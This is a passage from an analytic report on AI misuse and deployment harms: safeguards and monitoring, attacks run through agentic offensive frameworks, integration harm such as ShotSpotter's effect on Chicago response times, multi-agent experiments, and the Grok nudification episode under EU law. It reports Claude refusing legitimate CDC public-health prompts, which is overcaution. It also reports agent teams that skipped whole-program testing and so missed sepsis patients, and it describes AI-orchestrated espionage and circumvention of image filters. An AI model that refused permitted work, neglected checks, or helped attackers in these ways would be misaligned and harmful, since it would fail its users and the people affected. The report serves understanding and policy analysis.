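Anderljung and colleagues also describe a "Misuse Chain", the steps that must happen before a misuse causes harm. Measures at the capabilities stage limit what a would-be wrongdoer can do, for example by controlling who can use a model and for what. Measures at other stages leave people with the capability but are meant to prevent harmful use or limit the damage.

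The case for restricting capabilities is stronger when the potential harm is large, other defences are weak, and the restriction can be targeted to spare most legitimate users. The case is weaker for phishing emails, because email scanners already catch many of them and a restriction would affect almost everyone who writes emails.

A developer also needs to know whether a model would help a wrongdoer. Hoffmann describes two tests from work by Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry. Plausibility is whether the model can do the malicious task at all, and performance is how well it can do it. Developers often look for plausible misuses by red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results. To measure performance, developers should compare the model with the methods people already have. ChatGPT easily passes the plausibility test for phishing emails, but it may add little for a fraudster who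 already has a good template. Goldstein and Sastry add a third question, whether people actually use the system for that purpose.

Narayanan and Kapoor think we learn little from red-teaming a model to see whether someone can misuse it, because "the answer is always yes". They would use red-teaming to find out early what attackers are becoming able to do, so that others can prepare. They also doubt that developers should lead this work, because a company has an incentive not to look for serious hacking abilities in its model. If it found one it could not remove, it would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model people could use for attacks.

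### From training data to account bans

Developers can start by leaving dangerous material, such as examples of cyberattacks, out of a model's training data. This is unlikely to remove hacking ability entirely, because hacking probably relies heavily on general programming skill, which a developer can't remove without ruining the product. To judge whether leaving the material out was worthwhile, we would need to know how much hacking ability the model lost and how much less useful it became to programmers and network security staff. Anderljung and colleagues call for numerical estimates of this kind.

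Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests, or add filters around it. These safeguards can block legitimate work too. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic worked with the government and partner companies to let the agency use the model in a way that suited its work.

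The CDC's experience supports vetted access, in which a developer checks who its customers are and allows trusted ones to do more. A public health agency has good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases, but a model can't verify from a prompt that it is talking to one. Vetting eases the trade-off because the developer knows more about who is asking. It doesn't settle what a trusted customer may do, as Anthropic found with the Department of Defense, and it works only if the people using an account are the ones the developer approved. Developers can also stage a release by giving a powerful new model to a few customers first.

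Account monitoring also uses more information than a single request contains, since an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from the same account and may be able to connect them to a real attack. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore argued that finding misuse afterwards is a much easier technical problem than building safety into the model, and that the risk of losing an account or facing prosecution might deter some people. But they complained that developers published too little to show how well monitoring worked, with the Microsoft and OpenAI report on state-sponsored hackers as a small exception.

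OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to its October 2025 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*. It found that they mostly used AI to speed up familiar methods. Anthropic described a more ambitious case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 it detected hackers, whom it believed to be working for the Chinese state, using Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The company banned the accounts and notified the organisations affected, but the hackers had already succeeded in a small number of cases.

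These reports are good evidence that monitoring catches some serious misuse, but they don't provide a reliable estimate of how much it catches, because developers can count only what they find and they choose which cases to publish. A rise in reported cases could come from more misuse, better detection or both.

### Protecting targets from AI-assisted attacks

Narayanan and Kapoor think the main defences against misuse should sit where attacks arrive. For phishing, these include email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message. They acknowledge that this moves much of the burden from developers to the rest of society.

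Recent evidence from Britain supports the case for such defences, but also shows that they are under pressure. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, about attackers who use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model work through the steps of a cyberattack. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers combined the frameworks with cheap open models or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers.

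The most prominent framework was Artex, which was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC describes these frameworks as software originally designed for red-teaming, so an attacker who runs one with a general-purpose model is misusing both the framework and the model.

The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The tools let them work faster, more thoroughly, more cheaply and far more often. An exposed password or key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. Goldstein and Sastry's distinction is useful here because a plausibility test would have missed this change, since people could already carry out such attacks without the models.

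The agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. The attacks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future frameworks may be stealthier. This is more encouraging for a company with a competent security team than for a small charity or local council that has put off its updates. David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

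AI also helps defenders find and repair weaknesses. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in early November that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said the rise in AI-assisted attacks had begun in September. The two statements may concern different measures, or the agency may have needed time to recognise the pattern.

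Prosecution comes last, after someone has attempted or done the harm. It can work against users the police can identify and reach, such as the schoolchildren in Spain who circulated fake nudes. Hackers working for North Korea or Russia have little to fear from a British court, and a developer can probably do no more to penalize them than ban their accounts.

### What changes once the weights are public

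A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can run a copy of the model, and the developer can't recall it. Publishing the weights removes some measures against misuse and weakens others.

| Measure | While the developer controls access | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer chooses what the model learns | The omission remains in the published model, but other people can train their copies further |
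| Refusals | The developer can correct and strengthen them | People can alter their own copies, and the developer cannot update them |
| Vetted access | The developer can turn customers away | The developer has nobody to vet |
| Monitoring and bans | The developer can review requests and close accounts | Companies that host the model can do this, but not for copies on private machines |
| Protection of targets | Works regardless of which model the attacker uses | Unchanged |
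| Prosecution | Account records may help identify the user | Investigators may have no such records |

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is especially worthwhile for a developer who plans to publish the model's weights. After publication, the developer can't rely on banning accounts to stop misuse, but every downloaded copy will have been trained without that material.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in the same essay that the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add beyond existing technology, was low for finding software vulnerabilities automatically and substantial for non-consensual intimate images. The cybersecurity estimate now looks out of date, because the NCSC names cheap, capable open models as one of the main reasons attacks have become easier to run at scale. The essay's proposal to require anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and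 report misuse still seems worthwhile. It would cover the many users who rent computing power from a hosting company, but not an attacker who runs a model on their own machines.

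## Integration harm: a working system in the wrong setting

Integration harm comes from a mismatch between a system and the setting where an organisation has put it. Hoffmann defines it largely by the absence of malfunction, harmful aim, misuse or attack. At Starbucks, for example, banning abusive accounts would not have given staff steadier hours, because nobody was abusing the scheduling tool.

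When a category is defined by exclusion, an investigator must rule out several other explanations, and outsiders often lack the records to do so. The category could also come to include any harm that lacks a better explanation. Investigators can guard against this by asking whether a change in the setting, such as more staff or a different rule, would reduce the harm while the software stayed the same. If so, there is a real mismatch between the software and its setting.

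### The ripple effect trap

The idea is older than Hoffmann's term. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) criticised computer scientists who tried to build fairness into an algorithm without considering the courts or employers that would use it. The paper describes five "traps" for designers, including the ripple effect trap, in which designers fail to understand how a new technology changes the behaviour and values of the social system it enters.

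Another of the five, the framing trap, helps explain why testing software on its own can miss this kind of harm. A developer might guarantee that a tool for assessing defendants treats racial groups equally if judges follow its recommendations. But judges follow them only sometimes, so the guarantee may not hold for the decisions that send people to jail.

Hoffmann writes of a "mismatched context", which suggests a tool moved out of its proper setting. Selbst and colleagues call this the portability trap and treat it separately from the ripple effect, which fits Hoffmann's main examples better. The Starbucks tool was made for scheduling shop staff, and Chicago's police used a gunfire detector to detect gunfire. Both tools were used in their intended settings, and the harm came from what they did to people's work.

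### ShotSpotter and emergency calls in Chicago

ShotSpotter, made by SoundThinking, uses microphones on buildings and lamp posts to detect gunfire. Software classifies the sounds and locates their source, a reviewer at the company checks for false alarms, and the police then send officers. The system is appealing because, by one estimate, people report only about 12% of gunfire. Chicago installed it in 12 of its 22 police districts between January 2017 and May 2018. Hoffmann dates the rollout to 2016, when the city was still running smaller tests.

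Topper and Ferrazares (2024), in *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, examined how ShotSpotter affected response times for calls to 911, the US emergency number. They obtained police records for 2016 to 2022 and focused on Priority 1 calls, which involve an imminent threat of death, injury or major damage to property. Districts received ShotSpotter at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in response times in districts that had it with the change over the same period in districts that did not. For example, if dispatch slowed by 80 seconds in districts with ShotSpotter and 20 seconds elsewhere, this method would attribute 60 seconds of the delay to ShotSpotter. They also adjusted for type of call, date and hour. The method assumes that response times would otherwise have followed similar trends across districts, and they found little sign of diverging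 trends in the year before installation.

ShotSpotter led to about 70 dispatches a day across the city. Each took about 20 minutes at the scene and, according to later data, involved an average of 3.35 officers, for a total of roughly 75 officer-hours a day. The number of gunfire reports that needed a rapid response doubled, though Hoffmann describes this as a doubling of dispatches. A district with sensors had about six alerts a day, compared with 73 Priority 1 calls in the average district.

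Even so, the delays were substantial. Dispatchers normally took about five minutes to find an available officer, and ShotSpotter added about one minute (23%). Officers normally arrived about 13 minutes after the call, and ShotSpotter added almost two (13%). The chance that a call led to an arrest fell by 9%. Normally about 3% of calls led to an arrest, so that is roughly three fewer arrests per thousand calls. In the version published in the Journal of Human Resources, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) report nearly identical figures for calls unrelated to gunfire.

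The timing of the delays is the best evidence that the alerts caused them. On days when a district had fewer officers than usual, dispatch slowed by 27%, compared with 14% on better-staffed days. Topper and Ferrazares found no clear delay in arrival during the morning and early afternoon, when alerts were rare, but between 3 and 11 p.m. the delay was nearly three minutes. The same software did less damage when the police had time to spare, as we would expect of integration harm.

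Each additional alert in a day was associated with a dispatch delay of about six seconds. At that rate, six alerts would explain only a little over half of the one-minute delay, so something else that changed at about the same time may have contributed. Adjusting for the obvious candidate, the data centres that the police opened in many of the same districts, made little difference. The arrival figures are less certain than the dispatch figures because about 45% of arrival times are missing. The results are no longer statistically significant if the ten districts that never had sensors are left out, though the estimates stay in the same direction.

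Chicago turned ShotSpotter off in September 2024, which made it possible to test the effect of removing it. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that Priority 1 responses then became 4.2 minutes faster in areas that had had sensors, about twice the improvement elsewhere. The difference of roughly two minutes is close to the delay Topper and Ferrazares estimated, but the Justice Project's analysis is much weaker than theirs. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* objects that it has no peer review or methodology document and ignores the seasons. The comparison with other areas partly accounts for the seasons, since they affect the whole city, but gun violence may be more seasonal in the districts that had sensors. The mayor, who had ended the programme, welcomed the analysis, while the chair of the city council's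 public safety committee wanted to challenge its methods, according to Axios' *Chicago pols clash over shot detection report* (2026).

ShotSpotter may have had benefits too. According to police figures obtained by South Side Weekly, officers arrived more than two minutes faster for its alerts than for 911 calls. But they were far more likely to help a victim, recover a gun or make an arrest when somebody had also called 911. Topper and Ferrazares found no significant change in gun arrests, gun crimes solved or the number of victims. If ShotSpotter had saved many lives, the city might reasonably have accepted the delays, but they would still have been integration harm, because the definition does not subtract a system's benefits from the harm it causes.

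The case fits the definition imperfectly for two reasons. First, some of the wasted time may have come from errors. Researchers writing in Vital City found that police in Kansas City were over 15% more likely to classify shots-fired incidents as unfounded in the area with ShotSpotter, possibly because the system mistook other loud noises for gunfire. Time an officer spends investigating a firework is partly the result of an AI failure. Second, AI has little to do with the shortage of officers, and a popular telephone line for reporting gunshots could have delayed other calls in the same way.

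### Starbucks and Amazon

The mismatch at Starbucks was that the algorithm optimised the company's costs rather than steady hours for its staff. The remedy could therefore be a change to the software, such as a minimum notice period, or a change in the shop, such as letting a manager refuse late changes. The setting was less purely the problem than in Chicago, because a different objective would have prevented much of the harm.

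Hoffmann's other example is an audit of Amazon's search and recommendation algorithms during the coronavirus pandemic. For popular vaccine-related searches, Amazon ranked products containing misinformation, such as books of conspiracy theories, above accurate ones. Customers who clicked on such products then saw more of them on their home page. The algorithms were meant to promote popular and relevant products, which can include conspiracy books. This does little damage when people are choosing a novel, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to get vaccinated.

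As at Starbucks, the system worked only by the company's standard. Customers who search for information about vaccines presumably want it to be accurate.

### Errors and people who fail to catch them

AI failure is easiest to separate from integration harm when somebody finds a specific error. The Arkansas home-care algorithm cut many disabled people's hours even though their needs had not changed. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and neither the state agency nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. Correcting the calculation would have helped the people affected. In Chicago, by contrast, even perfect detection of gunfire would have sent officers to gunshots nobody had reported.

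A case counts as failed oversight only if a person was supposed to catch the problem. In the UK English-test case, the testing company's software looked for the same voice on several recordings, a sign that someone had taken the test for other people. Two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a result invalid. Hoffmann suggests that they upheld so many of the software's implausible matches because of automation bias, the tendency to think a machine's output more objective than it is, and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial estimate. She notes that such biases are hard to see in single decisions but much easier to see across thousands.

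NarxCare, which gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids, is harder to classify. The vendor says the score should only inform decisions, but many states require prescribers to consult the system, and in some of them police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear losing their licence therefore follow the scores closely, and patients in severe pain have had trouble getting medicine. Hoffmann counts this as failed oversight because doctors don't feel free to overrule the score.

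This case could equally be integration harm, because even an accurate estimate of moderate risk could frighten a doctor into refusing the drug to a patient who needs it. Changing the rules on police access might help more than retraining the doctors or improving the score. The UK case is different because the reviewers failed to correct an error they had the authority to correct.

### The same model in different settings

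Real incidents rarely reveal what the same system would have done elsewhere. Experiments can, by keeping the model and changing what surrounds it.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two mathematics tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4 with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised, and then they took an exam without help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with books and notes alone or with one of the tutors. "GPT Base" resembled ordinary ChatGPT. The prompt for "GPT Tutor" included the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints rather than answers.

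Both tutors improved practice scores, by 48% for GPT Base and 127% for GPT Tutor. But on the exam, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than students who had never had AI (about 27 points out of 100, compared with 32). Students who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those without AI. The GPT Base group did not think they had learned less, so a school that relied on student feedback would probably have missed the problem.

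GPT Base was often wrong, which suggests AI failure. An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports that it answered correctly only 51% of the time when asked for an answer. The researchers checked whether students did especially badly on exam questions that resembled the problems GPT Base got wrong. They found little sign of this, and concluded that students had mostly used the tutor as a "crutch". The experiment can't tell us which safeguard mattered most, because GPT Tutor both had the right answers and withheld them. The experiment also changed the product's instructions rather than anything about the school, so the developer could have prevented the harm as easily as the deployer.

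For AI agents, the setting may consist largely of other agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine that used the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. Even treating only 27 of the 28 test patients with sepsis, at $4,000 each, and discharging the other 73 patients, at $500 each, would cost an average of $1,445.

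With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team's programs caught sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A model's good behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave in a different team.

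In the sepsis teams, each coding agent was responsible for one part of the program. The teams were less likely to test the whole program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, and try to fix it. Statistically, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less of it in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements.

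No patient was at risk. The same model did much better alone than in the team, and reorganising the team largely closed the gap. That supports treating the team's organisation as a cause, though some people would call a program that misses so many sepsis cases an AI failure.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. It compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios and five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four environments. The clinic figures are the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without another patient permanently losing theirs, and the others are percentages of the best achievable result.

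| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can message each other | Separate agents with a remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value beat the single agent in groups of four and eight |
| Software fixes competing for testing time before a release | 92% | 81% | 97% with a lead, a known order of priority and the last fix dropped |
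| Appointments at a fully booked clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% with firmer booking instructions |

In the fourth environment, which involved group orders and bookings, a single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as a team did. Agents often placed the order before reading a message about the request. When the researchers reran failed cases with checkout blocked until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured 73.1% of the requests, compared with 45.5% in a rerun without this block. At the clinic, however, Opus 5 agents that could not message each other succeeded more often than those that could.

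These results are weaker evidence of harm than of lost benefits, because finishing 30% of the possible work may still be better than having no agents at all. The clinic is the exception, since an urgent patient who misses an appointment could get sicker. The study also raises a problem for any remedy that depends on the deployer, because no single organisation has deployed the team if every patient brings their own agent. Paliskara and colleagues point out that systems that arise on their own do not always have a team lead available. The clinic could still change its booking system, because whoever controls the shared resource is in the best position to set rules for all the agents.

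### Doctors' skills after AI arrives

A tool can also change how people work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced software to help doctors spot adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, reports that the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, based on 1,443 examinations by 19 experienced doctors.

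If the software caused the decline, it had a clear ripple effect. Doctors would have come to rely on it because it worked well for some patients, and this would have harmed others it never examined. But the study had no control group, and a change in the patients or the season might explain the result. It also did not track whether any patients developed cancer. Incident databases are likely to miss such a slow loss of skill because it seldom makes the news.

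A newer Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of similar software. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using the software and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial used a different measure from the Polish study and doesn't rule out a moderate decline. Together, the two studies justify continuing to check doctors' unassisted performance, but not assuming that it will deteriorate.

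### What a deployer can do

Hoffmann's main remedy is an impact assessment tailored to each use and done before deployment. The deployer examines how the system will fit into existing work, consults the people it will affect, and uses the findings to change the design or decide not to use the system. Starbucks could simply have asked baristas how much notice they needed, and Chicago could have asked dispatchers how often they ran out of officers. In the Turkish school, the safer tutor incorporated teachers' knowledge of common mistakes.

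A deployer that buys finished software may be unable to change the algorithm, but it can change staffing, procedures and the number of places where it uses the system. VerBruggen (2025), a Manhattan Institute report fairly sympathetic to ShotSpotter, advises police departments to check before adopting ShotSpotter whether they have the resources to answer the extra alerts.

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a version of this, a fundamental rights impact assessment, before the first use of certain high-risk systems. The deployer must describe how it will use the system, how often and for how long, who is likely to be affected, and what harm they might suffer. It must also set out its arrangements for human oversight and complaints, and notify the authorities of the results. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk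 uses of this kind until 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It would do little for Hoffmann's main examples. It does not cover an ordinary private employer such as Starbucks or an online shop's search engine, and a gunfire detector does not clearly match any of the police uses on the Act's high-risk list. The assessment also focuses on people's rights, whereas the harm in Chicago came from a shortage of officers' time.

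Canada's federal government has had a Directive on Automated Decision-Making since 2019. It requires departments to complete a questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put a system into use. The answers place the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties, such as having a person make the final decision. Departments must publish the results. The directive does not apply to private companies or city police.

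There is little direct evidence that such assessments change decisions. Hoffmann recommends them without giving an example of one that altered or stopped a deployment. Canada's published results record how a department answered the questions, but not what it would have done otherwise. To find out, researchers would need the department's plans from before and after the assessment. The experiments with students and agents are encouraging because they show that changes to a system's surroundings can prevent harm, but they don't show that a compulsory form leads anyone to make those changes.

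Chicago tested ShotSpotter on a small scale, installed it in the most violent districts, evaluated it, and then expanded it to other districts. If the evaluation measured only how quickly officers reached gunfire, it would have made the system look good. An evaluation is useful only if it also covers the people the system might harm, who in this case were people calling about other emergencies.

### Whether side effects can be foreseen

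Some side effects of deployment are fairly easy to predict, although Hoffmann says that integration harm is often overlooked because the effects are hard to anticipate. In Chicago, anyone could have estimated how much officer time the alerts would take by multiplying the expected number of alerts by the time and officers each would need. The effect on other calls was harder to predict because, as Topper and Ferrazares point out, the alerts might have moved officers closer to crime and shortened their journeys. The calculation would not have reliably forecast response times, but it would have given Chicago a good reason to measure them.

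The agent experiments are a better example of surprise. Few people would have guessed that messaging would make the clinic's agents less successful, or that the most capable model would do worst in one team and best in another. Careful thought before deployment would probably not have been enough to predict these problems, but a trial in conditions close to the real setting would have revealed both.

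A short pilot might have missed the delays in Chicago, which took several months to become clear, partly because the number of alerts kept growing. A deployer can make later comparisons much more reliable by introducing a system in stages and choosing the order at random. It then needs to keep measuring the work that the system does not do, such as answering other emergency calls or examining patients without AI.

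The deployer should also decide in advance what result would make it change or withdraw the system, because once it has measured a side effect, it knows about the harm even if no one could have foreseen it at launch. Withdrawing the system reverses some harms more easily than others. Chicago could free its officers' time by ending the alerts, but doctors who have lost a skill may need retraining, and patients whose adenomas they missed may need another examination.

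## Between design and misuse: adapted models and weak safeguards

A single incident can involve several products whose makers had different aims. Suppose a company releases a general-purpose image model. Someone downloads it and trains a copy on sexual images. An app maker uses that copy to run a website that makes fake nude images from photographs of people, and a pupil pays the site to make one of a classmate.

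Hoffmann's definition applies to the finished product, so the website makes this a case of harm by design. The company that released the original model could also truthfully say that other people had misused its work. The two descriptions are compatible because one is about the website and the other is about the original model.

| Party | What it made or did | Label if we judge its product |
|---|---|---|
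| Base developer | Released a general image model | Misuse |
| Adapter | Trained a copy on sexual images | Misuse or harm by design, depending on what the copy was for |
| App maker | Sold a service that undresses people in photographs | Harm by design |
| Pupil | Uploaded a classmate's picture | None, since the pupil made no product, though the pupil wanted the fake nude |

The person who adapts a model is the hardest to place between design and misuse. Someone who trains a model to draw imaginary adults may be as unhappy about the website as the base developer is, but someone who trains it on photographs of a particular woman without asking her has built a tool for harming her. The two adapted models may look much the same from outside, so an investigator would need to see the training data or how the person who adapted the model described it to others.

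Sometimes an adapted model's purpose is obvious, and the model is harm by design even if the original was harmless. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, offenders train off-the-shelf models on child abuse imagery or on the likeness of a specific child, and sell the results to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery, found a web page with links to models adapted to the likenesses of 128 named victims.

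An incident record that allows only one label will therefore leave something out. Recording a label for each product would be more accurate, since the same incident could then count as harm by design for the website and misuse for the base model.

### Criminal chatbots on other companies' models

Chatbots sold to criminals are a similar case. In 2023 a seller on a hacking forum advertised WormGPT, a chatbot for writing scam emails and malware. It ran on GPT-J, an open model that the research group EleutherAI had published two years earlier. This was misuse of EleutherAI's model, but also harm by design on the part of the seller, who promoted the chatbot for crime.

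The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original chatbot was gone. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks described two newer chatbots sold under that name, one running on xAI's Grok and the other on Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral. The sellers were largely offering another company's model under a new name.

Even such a thin layer can be called a product, because the buyer pays for a service that somebody has set up and advertised for fraud. The base model's developer offered no such service. If a hacker gave Grok the same instructions for private use, that would be misuse of Grok.

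### Grok and the undressed photographs

xAI supplied the model that somebody else adapted for crime as WormGPT, but it built the whole product involved in the Grok image episode of early 2026. Users of the social network X, which Elon Musk also controls, could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask it in a few words to undress them or change their pose. Grok often posted the result publicly.

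The best-known estimate, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, is that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December 2025, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This claim is stronger than the estimate supports, because the group counted images of people in swimwear and underwear as sexualised, and some of those images may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. Even a small fraction of the total would mean a very large number of victims.

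Musk replied that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and that it refuses illegal requests. He said that if it did something unexpected, somebody had manipulated it with hostile prompts and the company would fix the bug. He also warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. In Hoffmann's terms, he was describing the episode as misuse, perhaps with some attacks. X first limited image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. In mid-January it announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

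Critics put much more of the blame on xAI. Vergnolle writes that the company had removed Grok's guardrails or never built them, "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". She cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, which suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. The staffing figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because filters do most of the blocking and other engineers may have worked on them. xAI had also offered a "spicy" mode for sexual content since 2025. The mode shows that the company wanted Grok to make sexual images, but not that it wanted images of people who had not consented.

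Some critics used the word "misuse" without excusing the developer. techUK's *Grok nudification and addressing online harms to women and girls* calls the episode a "blatant misuse of technology" and, in the same sentence, criticises Musk's "flippant response". In a joint statement, 61 privacy authorities also raised concerns about the product as well as its users. They singled out image and video generation built into widely accessible social media platforms as a problem, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*.

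On the public evidence, misuse is the better label under Hoffmann's definition, because users chose the victims and nobody has shown that xAI wanted those people harmed. But this label puts the Grok case in the same category as a hacker's use of ChatGPT for phishing, although refusing to undress people in photographs is much easier for a model than recognising a phishing email. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Koever, 2026) points out that OpenAI and Google already block prompts for nude images of real people, though users can get around the blocks. X introduced a block within weeks of the outcry. A useful incident record would therefore note how easily users got the harmful output and whether comparable products blocked it.

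### Investigations and lawsuits over Grok

The European Commission opened an investigation in January 2026 under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. It was still open on 3 December. By then, X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or closely enough related to it that X had to include it. She also found that one report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

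If the Commission accepts her reading, X could have broken the law whatever it intended. This would be much easier to prove than harm by design, because the Commission would only have to compare X's reports with the service X was running.

Other proceedings address purpose more directly. Vergnolle reports lawsuits alleging that xAI trained Grok on child sexual abuse material and failed to use "industry-standard guardrails". In March 2026 Le Monde reported that French prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If they proved that, it would be hard to keep describing the episode as something only users wanted.

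### How EU law reads a developer's purpose

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as set out in its instructions, sales material, public statements and technical documentation. An advert that offers to undress an ex-girlfriend is therefore evidence of the system's purpose, even if the terms of service forbid that use.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. For example, the developer of a face-swapping app meant for holiday jokes can easily foresee that somebody will use it to put a colleague's face into pornography.

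The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the Act's original prohibitions had already combined the two ideas before the nudification ban. They made providers responsible for not releasing a system "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose and for guarding against foreseeable misuse, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025). The Council and the Parliament added the nudification ban to the Commission's November 2025 proposal, and their final text was more detailed than either had first suggested, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

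### Article 5(1a) and the two ways to break the ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 of the AI Act to ban systems that generate child sexual abuse material, and systems that generate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. Article 5(1a), which has applied since 2 December 2026, limits who is responsible.

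A provider breaks the ban if the system's intended purpose is to generate such material. This rule covers the dedicated apps and makes the usual tick-box defence much weaker. Under recital 12, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, a system meant for intimate images of real people should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted, which a box ticked by the uploader would hardly provide.

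A provider without such a purpose can also break the ban, but only if several conditions hold together:

- The system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
- Getting that outcome does not require significant technical modification.
- The system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

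"Reproducible" presumably means that one chance result is not enough. The ban also doesn't stop providers from developing models that are technically capable of producing such images (recital 12).

The ban came too late for the images of January 2026, but a similar product would now have trouble with all three conditions. Thousands of people got such images from Grok without modifying anything, and the block came only after the outcry. Even so, much of what Grok made would fall outside the ban if the people pictured were adults, because Recital 12 excludes partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity. That exclusion would cover many pictures of women in bikinis. X's own January restriction was wider than the ban in this respect.

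A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system in order to generate the prohibited material. A photographer who retouches wedding pictures with a tool that has weak safeguards does not break it, and neither does someone whose tool produces a nude by accident.

The AI Act probably doesn't cover the pupil in the opening example, because its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. Other laws have to cover them, and many do. *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill* (Bailie, 2026) reports that England and Wales have made it an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consented, and that in South Korea creating a sexual deepfake carries up to seven years in prison.

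### Who answers for a modified model

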